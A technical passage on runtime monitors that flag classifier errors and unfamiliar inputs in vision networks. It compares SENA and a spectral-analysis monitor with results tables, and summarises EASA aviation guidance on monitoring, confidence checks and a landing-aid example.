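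A monitor meant to catch a network's errors can learn from errors the network has already made. *SENA* (Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, 2023) does this with distances between features. For each class, it records the features of training pictures that the network classified correctly and of those it got wrong. It keeps the most typical tenth of the correct ones as representatives, then measures the distances among the representatives and from the representatives to the mistakes.

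These two sets of distances usually overlap. The threshold is the mean of the distances in the overlap plus one standard deviation. For example, correct cats might be 2 to 10 units apart and misread cats 6 to 16 units from the correct ones. If the distances between 6 and 10 average 8, with a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is 9. When the network calls a new picture a cat, the monitor rejects the answer if the picture's average distance to the representative cats is more than 9.

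The choice of training mistakes makes the monitor weak against near-neighbour classes. The cat monitor is trained on cats that the network called something else, but in operation it has to catch other things that the network calls cats. It would accept a dog with an average distance of 7, and none of the mistakes in its training data would have led it to reject the dog.

Unlike many error monitors, SENA did face unseen classes, in 16 of its 38 tests. Ferreira and colleagues scored all errors together, on known and unseen classes, with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

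$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of wrong answers the monitor rejects, $TN$ the number of right answers it accepts, $FP$ the number of right answers it rejects, and $FN$ the number of wrong answers it accepts. The score is about 0 for random verdicts and 1 for perfect ones. The perfect novelty monitor in the 1,000-input example would score 0.45. The table shows three tests with CIFAR-10 as the known data.

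| Unseen classes | SENA | Boxes | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| House numbers | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| LSUN scenes | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

Both SENA and the box monitor had their lowest score of all 16 tests on CIFAR-100, the set with the closest unseen classes. The box monitor, which uses only correct examples, did slightly better there, so learning from mistakes gave SENA no advantage on that set. The two had the same average rank across the 16 tests. On known classes with changes such as blur or rotation, the box monitor ranked first, but both methods raised many false alarms.

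The gap between these two monitors and the output-based scores may be partly due to how the thresholds were set. Ferreira and colleagues set every threshold from training data alone because they wanted realistic conditions. A network makes very few mistakes on its own training pictures, so there is little evidence for where to set a confidence threshold.

Arunan J (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, trained a separate network to predict the errors of a ResNet-50. The monitor reads the values at five points in the ResNet-50 and treats them as signals. At each point it computes the signal's frequencies, its variation at several scales, and statistics such as the mean and variance. A small recurrent network then processes the five summaries in order and outputs the probability that the ResNet-50's answer is wrong. The monitor adds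 about 5% more parameters and takes 15 milliseconds per picture.

The underlying theory is that errors disturb the flow of information between layers. The paper measures this as spectral drift,

$$D_k = \lVert \mathcal{F}(A_k) - \mathcal{F}(A_{k+1}) \rVert_2$$

where $A_k$ holds the values at point $k$ and $\mathcal{F}$ converts them to frequencies. Average drift was 6.99 for wrong answers and 6.86 for right ones, with a standard deviation of about 1 in each group. A difference that small is statistically clear over 10,000 pictures but nearly useless for judging one. If both groups follow bell curves, ranking pictures by drift alone would give an AUROC of only about 54%.

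Arunan J trained the monitor first on the classifier's natural mistakes, then added rotated, shifted and noisy pictures, and finally adversarial ones. Three training runs from different random starting points gave AUROCs of 90.9%, 50.0% and 96.2% on natural mistakes, so one of the three did no better than chance. The AUROC of the 90.9% version was 95.8% without the frequency analysis. Arunan J warns that differences in training may explain the rise, but the result doesn't support the idea that frequencies reveal errors.

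There are other reasons for caution. The monitor learned from mistakes in the validation set, and the reported results are also for validation mistakes, but the paper doesn't describe keeping the two groups separate. Softmax confidence scored 50.5%, no better than guessing, although it reached 86.9% when Yang and colleagues counted ordinary ImageNet mistakes among the inputs to reject. A preliminary trial on a ResNet-18 reached only 51.9%.

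All the spectral monitor's tests used CIFAR-10's own ten classes, so they provide no evidence about unseen classes. Its training could include pictures of other classes, but it would then probably have the same limits as an extra "none of these" output.

### What aviation guidance asks for

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. This concept paper describes what the agency is likely to expect from applicants, but it is not yet a binding rule. Several of its numbered objectives concern monitors.

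| Objective | What the developer should provide |
|---|---|
| DA-02 | requirements for monitoring operating conditions and performance, and for detecting out-of-distribution inputs |
| EXP-04 | an indication of confidence in each output, based on measurements or an estimate of uncertainty |
| EXP-05 | a check that inputs stay within the specified conditions, in both range and distribution |
| EXP-06 | a check that outputs stay within the specified performance limits |
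| EXP-07 | a check that confidence stays at the specified level |
| EXP-08 | a record of what these three checks report |

The list covers all three monitors in the runway study, so a developer who follows it can't choose between novelty and error monitoring. EASA treats operating conditions and the distribution of inputs as parts of one objective, EXP-05, whereas Dario and colleagues separate them.

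None of these objectives sets a maximum number of missed errors or false alarms, and none singles out unseen classes that resemble known ones. A confidence check alone wouldn't catch such classes, as the fox labelled "dog" with 98% confidence shows. EASA does tell developers to pay attention to detecting and managing novelties when they define the operating conditions. It adds that some conditions in computer vision need a "semantic approach", meaning that they concern what a picture shows. "The camera sees a runway and not a taxiway" is one such condition, and checking it requires telling runways from taxiways, which is the ability the monitor is supposed to supervise.

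Regulators are still developing formal rules. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026 it released a proposed new version of the concept paper, which it says extends the guidance to advanced automation, including operations with no human present (EASA, 2026). In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests questions to put to applicants, including what the system should not be used for and how the operator will detect drifting data and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

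The 2024 guidance also uses a real landing aid as a worked example. Daedalean built it for small aircraft in clear daylight. The aid shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path, and marks each output with its uncertainty and validity. Its monitoring functions check the sensors, image characteristics and system health. They then control whether the landing guidance is shown, and signal when the pilot should abort the landing. A design like this needs a rule for how many rejected pictures justify an abort. At the rejection rate in the runway study, about two pictures in five, a system that aborted after a single rejection would probably complete very few landings.
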